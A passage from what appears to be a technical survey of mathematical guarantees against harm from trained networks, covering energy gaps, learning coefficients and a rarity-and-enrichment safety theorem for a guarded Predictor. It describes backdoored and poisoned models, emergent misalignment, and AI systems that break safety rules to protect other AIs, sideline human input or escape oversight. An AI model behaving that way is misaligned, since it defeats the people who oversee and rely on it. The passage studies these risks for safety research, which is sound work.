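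For a bounded non-linearity, one usually verifies this condition with the Holley-Stroock argument, so the factor $e^{-2h/\sigma^2}$ returns. But $h$ now measures the bounded part of one unit's energy, which need not grow with the number of units. With $h=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.05$, the guaranteed rate is again slower by a factor of $e^{20}$, whether the network has a thousand units or a billion.

In the limit of infinite $N$, every training run from the same starting distribution gives the same network function. The probability of harm over training runs is therefore either 0 or 1, and examining the limiting network is enough to determine which. For finite $N$, the output differs from the limit by an error that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Fan Chen, Zhenjie Ren and Songbo Wang showed in 2022 that, under suitable conditions, such an error remains controlled however long training lasts.

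Suppose the output of a network with $N$ units has a mean squared error of at most $1/N$ on a given input, measured from the safe limit, and harm requires a difference of at least 0.1. With 10,000 units, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of harm on that input by $1/(10{,}000\times0.01)=1\%$. If the units were independent and each contributed between $-1$ and $1$, the bound would be below $10^{-21}$. Training makes the units interact, so proving a bound that small requires more than controlling the average error.

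This result is the most promising of the non-convex results for a network with one hidden layer. It does not extend directly to deep networks, because stacking layers multiplies their effects and the output is no longer linear in the distributions. The noise also changes the objective, and reducing the noise to improve the fit weakens the guaranteed convergence rate exponentially.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

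All the Langevin results above rely on small steps. On a quadratic loss with curvature $c$, a gradient step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\alpha c$. If $c$ exceeds $2/\alpha$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the parameters diverge. Theorists therefore choose a step size well below $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature.

In practice the curvature adapts to the step size $\alpha$. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradients computed on the full dataset. The largest curvature rose during training until it reached about $2/\alpha$, then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. With small random batches, the largest curvature generally settles lower.

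The Gibbs measure is a poor approximation near this edge. For a quadratic loss with added Gaussian noise, the true long-run variance of a parameter exceeds the Langevin prediction by a factor of $2/(2-\alpha c)$. This factor is 2 at $\alpha c=1$ and 20 at $\alpha c=1.9$. In the second case, if harm begins when the parameter is five predicted standard deviations above its value at the minimum, the Langevin model gives a probability of harm of 3 in 10 million, but the true probability is 13%.

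Large steps can also carry a run out of its valley without any noise. Suppose the two-weight network is trained without weight decay from $(2.5, 0.41)$, right next to the curve of minima. With infinitesimal steps, training ends at about $(2.50, 0.40)$, where the curvature is 6.4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 is stable only up to a curvature of 4. It swings back and forth across the valley ever more widely, lands near the saddle point at the origin after eight steps, and then converges to $(-1,-1)$ in the opposite valley.

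The barrier between the two valleys is 0.5, and in the small-step theory a noise-free run can never cross it. A proof that fine-tuning stays in a safe valley must therefore use the actual step size. It also needs an upper limit on the curvature along the whole path, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiments the curvature kept rising until it reached the edge of stability.

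## Whether the training loss can tell harmful networks from safe ones

A proof that works through the training loss needs two premises to conclude that harm is unlikely:

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the training run is at a setting whose loss is less than $g$ above the minimum.
2. Every harmful setting has a loss at least $g$ above the minimum.

The probability of harm is then at most $\delta$. Strong convexity, the PL condition and the Poincaré inequality can all help prove the first premise, but not the second, which is the energy gap that Oberman assumes.

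A proof that bounds the probability of harm needs some premise about where harm lies, even if the loss is strongly convex. Suppose a theorem uses only facts about the loss, the noise and the starting point, and its bound holds for every failure region that excludes the minimum. The bound must then hold for the region that contains every parameter setting except the minimum. Noisy training is in that region with probability 1, so the bound has to be 1.

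With an energy gap, the largest possible failure region is the set of all settings with a loss at least $g$ above the minimum. The best bound from the gap alone is therefore the probability that training is in that set. For 100 standard normal weights with a quadratic loss, the average loss at equilibrium is 50. A gap of 50 then gives a bound of 48%, a gap of 60 gives 8% and a gap of 80 gives 0.01%. To be useful, the gap has to be clearly larger than the excess loss from noise. A tighter bound needs more information about the failure region, such as its volume.

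The gap depends on the training data, because the training loss is an average over examples. Suppose a harmful network's loss is higher than a safe one's by an average of $c$ on a fraction $q$ of the examples, and the same on the rest. The gap is then $qc$. An extra loss of 5 on one example in 5,000 gives a gap of only 0.001.

### Inputs absent from the training data

If a network misbehaves only on inputs that the training data do not contain, then $q=0$ and there is no gap. The unused weight that never moved from its starting value is a minimal example. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a more realistic example in which an agent learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. Both strategies fit the training episodes perfectly and led to different behavior only when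 the coin was moved.

For a large enough network, the gap is provably zero. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points with $d$ features each. For 1,000 examples with 10 features, that is 2,010 parameters. With two more parameters, a network can fit the same 1,000 examples and also give any chosen answer to one more input. If that answer is harmful, the network is harmful despite its perfect training loss.

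This argument does not apply when the training outputs outnumber the parameters, as they can in language-model pre-training. It also shows only that a harmful perfect fit exists, not that training is likely to find it. But the claim that there is an energy gap covers every harmful setting, so one exception refutes it.

Held-out tests do not solve the problem if their inputs come from the same source as the training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with equal performance can use different internal algorithms, and so may behave differently in new situations. They conclude that standard evaluation cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems.

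### A rare trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A network with a backdoor can behave well on every training example, and finding the trigger may be computationally infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two existence theorems about such backdoors. In both, "efficient" means running in at most polynomial time.

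- *Detection by queries.* If secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored counterpart that an efficient algorithm cannot tell apart from it by asking questions. Without a secret key, the algorithm cannot find even one input on which the two differ. Someone with the key can change the output for any input by altering that input slightly.
- *Detection with full access.* If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, a standard method of training on random features has backdoored versions that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from honest ones, even with the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for some networks with one hidden layer, on the assumption that a clique hidden in a random graph is hard to find.

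Both theorems imply that no useful energy gap can exist in these settings unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. Under the first theorem, an algorithm that checks every training example cannot find one where the backdoored network differs from the original, except with negligible probability, so the two networks have the same training loss. Under the second, calculating the training loss is itself an efficient test. If backdoored networks always had a higher loss than honest training typically reaches, this test would detect them, which would contradict the theorem.

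The theorems show that a malicious trainer could produce a backdoored network, but not that honest training ever does, and the full-access results do not cover deep transformers. A harm bound for honest training could still hold if backdoored networks were rare enough, but proving it would require showing that they are rare by some means other than the loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues also examine remedies that do not require detecting the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the provider ran the training correctly, with trustworthy randomness. This works if the provider supplies only computing power, but is much harder if the provider also supplies the expertise. Further gradient descent may not remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable it if the customer knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

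The training loss depends only on a network's current outputs. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing those outputs can certify how the network will behave after another training update.

An attacker can also try to install a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if the rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of these examples, the backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training, because the training that installs the rule is also a way of learning it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no effective backdoor that the defender could not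 recover. The result does not show how a defender would get examples of the trigger.

Poisoned data make the energy gap negative. The training set then contains examples on which the backdoor lowers the loss, so a network without the backdoor has a higher loss than one with it.

### Harm that the training data reward

A negative gap can arise without an attacker. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that is meant to benefit its users but is scored on the time they spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted can score well because it holds their attention. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that language models may pick up some misaligned behaviour by imitating human text, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a very capable system might learn from accurate data that human decisions are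 comparatively poor, and quietly sideline human input.

When harmful networks have lower training loss than safe ones, better optimization increases the probability of harm. For example, if two valleys in the loss are equally wide and the minimum of the harmful one is lower by 0.01, the harmful valley has a probability of 88% at equilibrium with noise $\sigma^2=0.01$. Reducing the noise to $\sigma^2=0.002$ raises this to 99.995%.

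### When the gap is too small

Even a positive gap does not guarantee that training favours safe networks, because there may be far more harmful networks near the harmful minimum than safe ones near the safe minimum. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory quantifies this trade-off for Bayesian learning, which produces a distribution over parameter settings instead of a single network. After $n$ training examples, a setting $w$ has weight proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nf(w)}$, where $f$ is the average loss. Apart from the prior, this is the Gibbs measure with noise $\sigma^2=2/n$, so more data have the same effect as less noise.

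Consider a region around one local minimum with loss $\ell$. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the total weight of such a region as approximately

$$e^{-(n\ell+\lambda\log n)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the region's learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard rises: the volume of settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A small coefficient therefore means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

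For the loss $w^2$, the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. A bowl with $d$ curved directions has $\lambda=d/2$. For the two-weight network without weight decay, the minima form a curve and these settings form a strip around it with width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is $\frac12$ rather than 1. A direction in which the loss rises like the fourth power of the distance adds $\frac14$ to $\lambda$, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

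The term $\lambda\log n$ follows from this definition. The factor $e^{-nf(w)}$ gives substantial weight only to settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the region's minimum. The volume of these settings is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so minus the logarithm of the volume is $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant.

Suppose a safe region has a gap of $\ell = 0$ and a coefficient of $\lambda = 50$, while a harmful region has a gap of $\ell = 0.001$ and a coefficient of $\lambda = 10$. The region with the lower value of $n\ell+\lambda\log n$ has more weight.

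| Examples $n$ | Safe region | Harmful region | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460.5 | 102.1 | $e^{358}$ in favour of harmful |
| 100,000 | 575.6 | 215.1 | $e^{361}$ in favour of harmful |
| 527,000 | 658.7 | 658.7 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 690.8 | 1,138.2 | $e^{447}$ in favour of safe |

The energy gap holds in every row. With 10,000 examples it contributes only 10 to the harmful region's total, while the difference in coefficients contributes 368 to the safe region's. The two regions have equal weight when

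$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{50-10}{0.001}=40{,}000,$$

which is at about 527,000 examples. More data do not help at first. The advantage of the harmful region grows until $n=40{,}000$ and only then starts to shrink.

The switch is abrupt. Around the crossover, about 15,000 additional examples shift the odds from 1,000 to 1 in favor of the harmful region to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the safe one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps between regions as typical of singular models, which include neural networks. The formula leaves out smaller terms. Each unit of difference in these terms between the two regions would move the crossover by roughly 1,100 examples.

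The outcome depends on which region has the smaller coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that this could be the harmful region, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that satisfies most training examples may be simpler. For a backdoor the opposite seems at least as plausible, since the network has to behave well, recognize the trigger and then behave differently. If both regions had the same loss and the harmful one had the coefficient of 50, the safe region would have $10^{160}$ times as much weight at $n=10{,}000$. A harm bound could then replace the energy gap with a proved lower limit on the coefficient of every harmful region.

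Nobody has proved that gradient descent selects regions in this way, and Levine calls it a central open question. Experiments on small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input provide some support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. However, the theory predicts this order as the number of examples grows, whereas the experiments observed it as the number of training steps grew.

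### Estimates of the coefficient

Calculating $\lambda$ exactly is feasible only for small models. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it around one trained network. The method runs Langevin dynamics from the trained weights, with an extra force that pulls the samples back towards them. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this method for transformer language models and gives the estimate as

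$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average loss of the samples}-\text{loss of the trained network}\bigr),$$

where a larger $n\beta$ keeps the samples closer to low loss. A quadratic loss provides a check. Without the extra force, $n\beta=2/\sigma^2$ and the average excess loss is $d\sigma^2/4$, so the estimate is $d/2$, as it should be.

According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a large $n\beta$ makes the estimate less biased but noisier, and a small one may let the samples escape into another valley. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several sampling algorithms on deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known, at sizes up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter performed best.

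No such check exists for language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) notes that researchers have applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter model that scores answers. It also reports that, with standard settings, sampling moves each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull towards the trained weights can preserve the predictions, but one strong enough to do so determines the estimate almost by itself.

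Ji and colleagues perturbed one component of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at a time, keeping to perturbations that hardly changed the model's predictions. They compared the curvature of the loss for each component with the effect of removing that component on a bracket-matching task. Changes in the two measures between successive stages of training had a median correlation of 0.51, largely because of a trend shared across the whole model. This is modest evidence that the geometry of the loss reflects what a network computes.

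A harm bound requires coefficients for all harmful regions, including those that nobody has found. Even a perfect estimator would not provide them all, because it measures only the region around a network that someone already has.

### Ways to create a gap

The most direct remedy is to include harm in the training loss. A developer can write a set of safety queries with correct answers and add 0.1 times the average loss on them to the training objective. Suppose a network counts as harmful if it fails at least 1% of these queries, each failure adds at least 5 to the loss on that query, and the network does no better than a safe one on the rest. The added term is then at least $0.1\times0.01\times5=0.005$ larger for every harmful network than for a safe one. In the two-region example, this raises the gap from 0.001 to 0.006, and the crossover falls from 527,000 examples to about 75,000 if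 the coefficients stay the same.

This makes the energy gap a consequence of how the developer defines harm rather than an assumption about networks, but the guarantee covers only failures on the chosen queries. A network that refuses all of them and complies with a differently worded request counts as safe, so the developer still needs an argument that the queries cover the harms that matter. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues needs the same kind of argument.

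Broader data help when a network behaves harmfully on ordinary inputs that the original data omitted. In the coin game, a developer could place the coin at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. If always moving right adds 2 to the loss in those episodes, the gap becomes $2\varepsilon$, or 0.02 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Levine lists the open problem of how likely a trained network is to keep moving right for a given $\varepsilon$. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the game presents its state to the network, not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two hidden units.

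Broader data are less useful against a deliberate trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ possible five-token triggers, and a dataset can include only a tiny fraction of them. If the data reward harm, more data of the same kind only favor harmful networks more strongly, so the developer has to change what the loss rewards.

A separate run-time check examines each answer or action before it takes effect, so it does not need a gap. *AI Safety* describes such a check, a predictor that estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty of a consequential action before a system carries it out. If the network produces a harmful answer with probability $p$ and the check misses a share $r$ of those answers, a harmful answer gets through with probability $pr$. If $p$ is unknown, the bound is $r$. Here $r$ must be the share missed among the harmful answers this network gives, and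 a developer who has never seen the trigger cannot measure $r$ on the answers that the trigger produces.

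## A harm bound from the rarity of dangerous networks

A harm bound can avoid relying on an energy gap by comparing dangerous networks with safe ones that have the same training loss. Bengio and colleagues prove such a bound without assuming convexity, and it holds at every step of training for any training algorithm. Applying it requires showing how rare dangerous networks are at each level of loss before training, and how much more common training makes them.

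### The Predictor and its guardrail

The theorem concerns the Predictor, a proposed network that estimates the probabilities of statements. Its training data separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data include only the fact that they wrote it, and the Predictor still has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. The training target is the posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. The loss is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query.

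A developer chooses a harmful event $H$, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of $H$ if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by a threshold $\alpha$ or more. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

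The same Predictor therefore produces both the answers and the check on them, and a bad one can get both wrong. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. This limit covers the whole deployment, whereas $\alpha$ applies to a single answer. These log-odds are calculated from the posterior, so a Predictor's own errors cannot make it count as safe.

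Suppose $H$ has a probability of one in a million if the system never answers, and $A_{\text{safe}}=0.69$. A Predictor then counts as safe if the probability of $H$ stays below about two in a million. If the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor to one in a million, the total probability of $H$ is at most about three in a million.

The paper does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, prompt injection, training data selected by an attacker, agents built on top of the Predictor, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. It also covers only harms that require many prediction errors or very large ones.

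The posterior itself must also be safe behind the guardrail, and the paper assumes this separately. Small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01 and the increases add, the odds of $H$ rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the posterior were dangerous in this way, predictors very close to it would generally be dangerous too, and the bound would be useless.

### The theorem and its proof

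A loss band is the set of Predictors whose loss falls in one of the narrow, equal-width intervals that divide the range of possible losses. Let $D$ be the set of dangerous Predictors, and let $p_t(D\mid B)$ be the probability that a Predictor is dangerous after $t$ training steps, given that its loss is in band $B$. At $t=0$, this is the fraction of freshly initialized networks in the band that are dangerous.

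- The rarity term $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest value of $p_0(D\mid B)$ in any band.
- The enrichment factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a number for which $p_t(D\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\;p_0(D\mid B)$ in every band and at every step.

The theorem states that $p_t(D)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$. To prove it, add up the bands:

$$p_t(D)=\sum_B p_t(D\mid B)\,p_t(B)\ \le\ \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,p_0(D\mid B)\,p_t(B)\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B p_t(B),$$

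and the last sum is 1.

The proof works for any values of $p_t(B)$, so training may move probability between bands in any way, and the objective need not be convex. Saddle points and separate valleys matter only if they change the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

An invented example with three bands shows how the terms combine.

| Loss band | Share of trained networks | Dangerous fraction at initialization | Enrichment | Contribution to the probability of danger |
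|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | $10^{-15}$ | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 1% | $10^{-12}$ | 1,000 | $10^{-11}$ |
| Low | 99% | $10^{-14}$ | 1,000,000 | $10^{-8}$ |

The true probability of a dangerous Predictor is about one in 100 million. The theorem gives a bound of one in a million, about 100 times higher, because it multiplies the worst fraction, from the middle band, by the worst enrichment, from the low band. A version in an appendix to the paper treats each band separately and avoids this overestimate.

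### How much the theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by algebra once one grants the limit on enrichment. If $R_{\text{shell}}=10^{-12}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}=10^6$, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}=10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. The bound is informative only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is below $1/R_{\text{shell}}$, so the rarer dangerous Predictors are, the more enrichment a developer can tolerate.

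The paper formally requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is almost no restriction. It also assumes that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had probability zero at the start. With finitely many bands, $C_{\text{bad}}$ can then always be set to one divided by the smallest non-zero dangerous fraction in any band. But that value makes the bound at least 1, so a useful bound depends on the claim that enrichment is far smaller than this.

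The paper acknowledges that nobody can currently calculate either term directly. It proposes a way to refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with nearly the same loss. If the search covers trained networks and finds many dangerous ones, at least one of the two terms must be large. Finding none would not prove that both terms are small.

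A simpler result in the paper does not depend on either term. The Predictor approaches the posterior as computation increases, so deploying it is safe in the limit if deploying the posterior is safe. The result does not specify how much computation is enough, and it does not cover the intermediate networks produced during training.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, and the Predictor must wrongly let through 100 replies to harm each one. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the dangerous fraction is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures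 are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

But the result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million.

One very simple flaw of this kind is to ignore whether a reply is sent. The guardrail acts on the difference between the estimated risk if the reply is sent and the estimated risk if it isn't. For a Predictor with this flaw, the difference is always zero, so with any positive $\alpha$ the guardrail lets every reply through. If the chatbot would harm its users without supervision, this Predictor is dangerous. A freshly initialized network whose outputs are all close to 50% behaves the same way, so at high loss most Predictors may have this flaw. Starting near 50% would make dangerous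 errors less likely, as the paper suggests, if the guardrail compared the risk itself with a threshold, but it compares the increase in risk.

Since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction in any band, a large fraction in just one band weakens the whole bound. A developer could avoid this by deploying only Predictors with a loss below some cutoff and taking the largest fraction over the bands below that cutoff. The paper also requires the loss to give safety-relevant queries a minimum weight, so that a Predictor that ignores the effects of its answers can't reach a very low loss.

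Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a network might develop a goal of its own during training. They reply that the cause of the errors does not matter, because harm still requires a coordinated pattern of errors and such patterns are rare. However, the cause affects how rare they are, because a network with a hidden goal would make all its errors for the same reason. The relevant fraction is then the share of networks in the band that have such a goal, which cannot be found by counting errors.

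An appendix replaces independence with geometry. Suppose the errors of the Predictors in a band point in a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible query. Harm-relevant errors occupy $m$ of these dimensions, so on average they make up a share $m/d$ of the total squared error. A Predictor is dangerous only if their share is at least some larger value $v$. The dangerous fraction is then at most

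$$\exp\left(-\frac d2\left[v\log\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right]\right).$$

Suppose 10,000 of a million dimensions are relevant to harm, so that the average share is 1%, and harm requires a squared error of at least 200 in those dimensions. The limit then depends heavily on the total error in the band.

| Total squared error in the band | Share needed for harm | Limit on the dangerous fraction |
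|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | $10^{-850}$ |
| 19,000 | 1.05% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 1% | None |

Doubling the total error eliminates what was an extremely strong bound, because an average Predictor then has enough error in the harmful dimensions. The argument must then rely on harm requiring errors with the right signs as well as the right size, and this formula does not account for signs.

The appendix's full bound for one band after training is

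$$\exp\left(K_{\text{train}}+K_{\text{init}}+\log N-d\,\Psi\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of different error patterns that would cause harm, and $K_{\text{init}}$ allows for an uneven distribution at initialization. $K_{\text{train}}$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the enrichment, and $d\Psi$ is the exponent from the geometric argument. In the first row of the table, $d\Psi$ is about 1,957, so the other terms could add up to 1,900 and still leave a bound of $e^{-57}$. According to the paper, the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss. This is a serious possibility, because most directions are nearly flat in the language models whose curvature researchers have measured.

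### Does training make them more common?

To keep enrichment small, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing among saved versions by how well each did in deployment. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. They argue that nothing in such training selects for dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident.

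Formally, the training process must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The paper illustrates the symmetry with a number that moves one step left or right at random, with odds that a published forecast can shift. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot use its forecasts to steer the number to $+5$ from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards $-5$. It can steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The requirement applies only to the training process. A network that starts from random weights will almost certainly lack the symmetry at first and may still lack it after training.

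The larger difficulty is that training can make a dangerous set of networks more probable, even when no training signal favors it, by removing other errors first. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the underlying effect for a quadratic loss, where training from a Gaussian initialization converges exponentially faster along steep directions than along flat ones.

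Suppose 101 weights start from independent standard normal distributions and the loss is quadratic with its minimum at zero. One hundred steep weights have curvature 1, and one flat weight has curvature 0.01. A network is dangerous if more than half its loss comes from the flat weight. Among untrained networks with a loss near 0.0007, about one in $10^{16}$ is dangerous. Noise-free gradient descent for 100 units of time shrinks the steep weights by a factor of $e^{100}$ but the flat one only by $e$. The average loss is then about 0.0007, and almost every network is dangerous.

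The enrichment factor is about $10^{16}$, which cancels the rarity completely. This happens even though the loss is strongly convex with a condition number of only 100 and the training uses no information about consequences. Each additional steep weight raises the logarithm of the enrichment by about 0.35. According to the paper, this logarithm should depend on the number of coordinated errors that harm requires, which is one here, and not on the number of dimensions.

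The example matters for the Predictor because queries that are rare in training contribute little to the average loss and so tend to produce flat directions. If safety queries are rare, training may correct errors on them last. Giving these queries more weight in the loss counteracts this. In the example, raising the curvature of the last weight to 1 removes the enrichment entirely. In the paper, the weight on safety queries must be positive, but the developer chooses its size.

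Uneven gradient noise can have a similar effect, as in the earlier two-valley example. If the valleys were equally deep, training would in the long run favour the quieter one by a factor of about $e^{20}$, or 485 million. If the quieter valley were harmful and held $10^{-12}$ of its loss band at the start, its share would rise to roughly 1 in 2,000.

Oberman, a co-author of the theorem, notes that the safety case assumes bounded enrichment. His example of exponential overshoot on an isotropic quadratic loss does not count against this assumption, because training in that example moves probability between bands without changing the shares within each band.

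### Enrichment in trained classifiers

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues came close to measuring enrichment within one band. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They stopped each of a million runs once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers.

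For comparison, they estimated how often each set of answers would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only networks with perfect training accuracy, which corresponds here to the loss band. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as the network becomes infinitely wide.

The sets of answers that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. All other sets therefore made up 2.30% of the runs but only 0.04% of the draws, an enrichment of about 60. In a second experiment, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and tested on 50 images. The sets that did not appear in both samples then made up 75.7% of the runs and 0.7% of the draws, an enrichment of about 110. The maximum possible enrichment for a 0.7% share of the draws is 143. These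 enrichments are rough because the samples themselves determined which sets belonged to each group.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the functions differ in volume. With clean labels, a few tens of functions occupy so much more of parameter space than the others that they dominate under either method. Random labels reduce this advantage, so other influences on training matter more. The Predictor may be closer to the noisy case because its data contain many uncertain and contradictory claims. However, recording them as claims should remove some of the noise.

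The match also depends on the training settings. With the Adam algorithm, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. An enrichment factor measured with one group of settings might therefore not hold for another. An earlier study, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found similar agreement for networks that learn Boolean functions and discussed possible evidence that training sometimes departs from random sampling.

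These results make it plausible that training roughly follows volume when the data are clean and the differences in volume are large. They cannot confirm that it does so for very rare sets. A million random draws would almost certainly miss a set with a share of $10^{-12}$. Even if training made that set a million times more likely, a million runs would produce one example on average.

### The volume of a trained network

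Scherlis and Belrose tried to measure volume directly. They estimated the probability that randomly initialized weights land in the neighbourhood of a particular trained network, where predictions differ only slightly from that network's. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

This figure shows why nobody can measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ by initializing networks and checking which are dangerous. A low-loss band contains many such neighbourhoods, but random sampling would find one only if there were an astronomical number of them. Any estimate for the bands that matter therefore has to be indirect.

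Scherlis and Belrose's method estimates the volume by picking random directions from the trained weights and measuring how far one can move along each before the predictions change too much. The estimates are correct on average, but a typical one is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few very long directions account for most of the volume and random sampling almost never picks them. Using data from the Adam algorithm to favour flatter directions improves the estimates, but how close they then are to the true volume is unknown.

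They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. One had ordinary training. The other, the "poisoned" network, had an extra loss term that encouraged errors on a set of held-out images, but it still achieved a low loss on the ordinary training images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller estimated volume, which supports the idea that badly behaved networks are rarer at the same loss. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, and it fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps. A bound that holds throughout training must also cover the period before that.

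Poor accuracy on held-out images is also very different from coordinated harm. The volume around one bad network does not determine the total share of networks that are bad, which depends on how many such neighbourhoods there are. Detecting a ratio of $10^{-12}$ between two volumes with exponents near 360 million would also require knowing each exponent to about one part in 30 million.

In the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, the probability that training produces a given network depends only on that network's initial probability and its loss. Scherlis and Belrose consider this "likely false" for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which valley training ends in, while the optimizer determines where in the valley it stops. If so, enrichment could be modest for a dangerous set that fills whole valleys and very large for one that occupies the flat part of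 a single valley.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is evidence that errors on unrelated questions can have a common cause. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. The training was supervised on a fixed dataset and did not reward any consequence in the world. Most of the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not show emergent misalignment consistently.

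One narrow change to the data made many unrelated answers go wrong together, so multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors would have greatly underestimated the risk. This is evidence against inferring that harm is rare because it takes many errors.

It provides less evidence about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The 20% is a share of answers, not of training runs, and the experiment did not compare networks with the same loss. The fine-tuning data were examples of bad behaviour, so the training signal was not neutral between good and bad conduct. GPT-4o had also already learned from pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Bengio and colleagues do not start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, and they record human text as something a particular source said.

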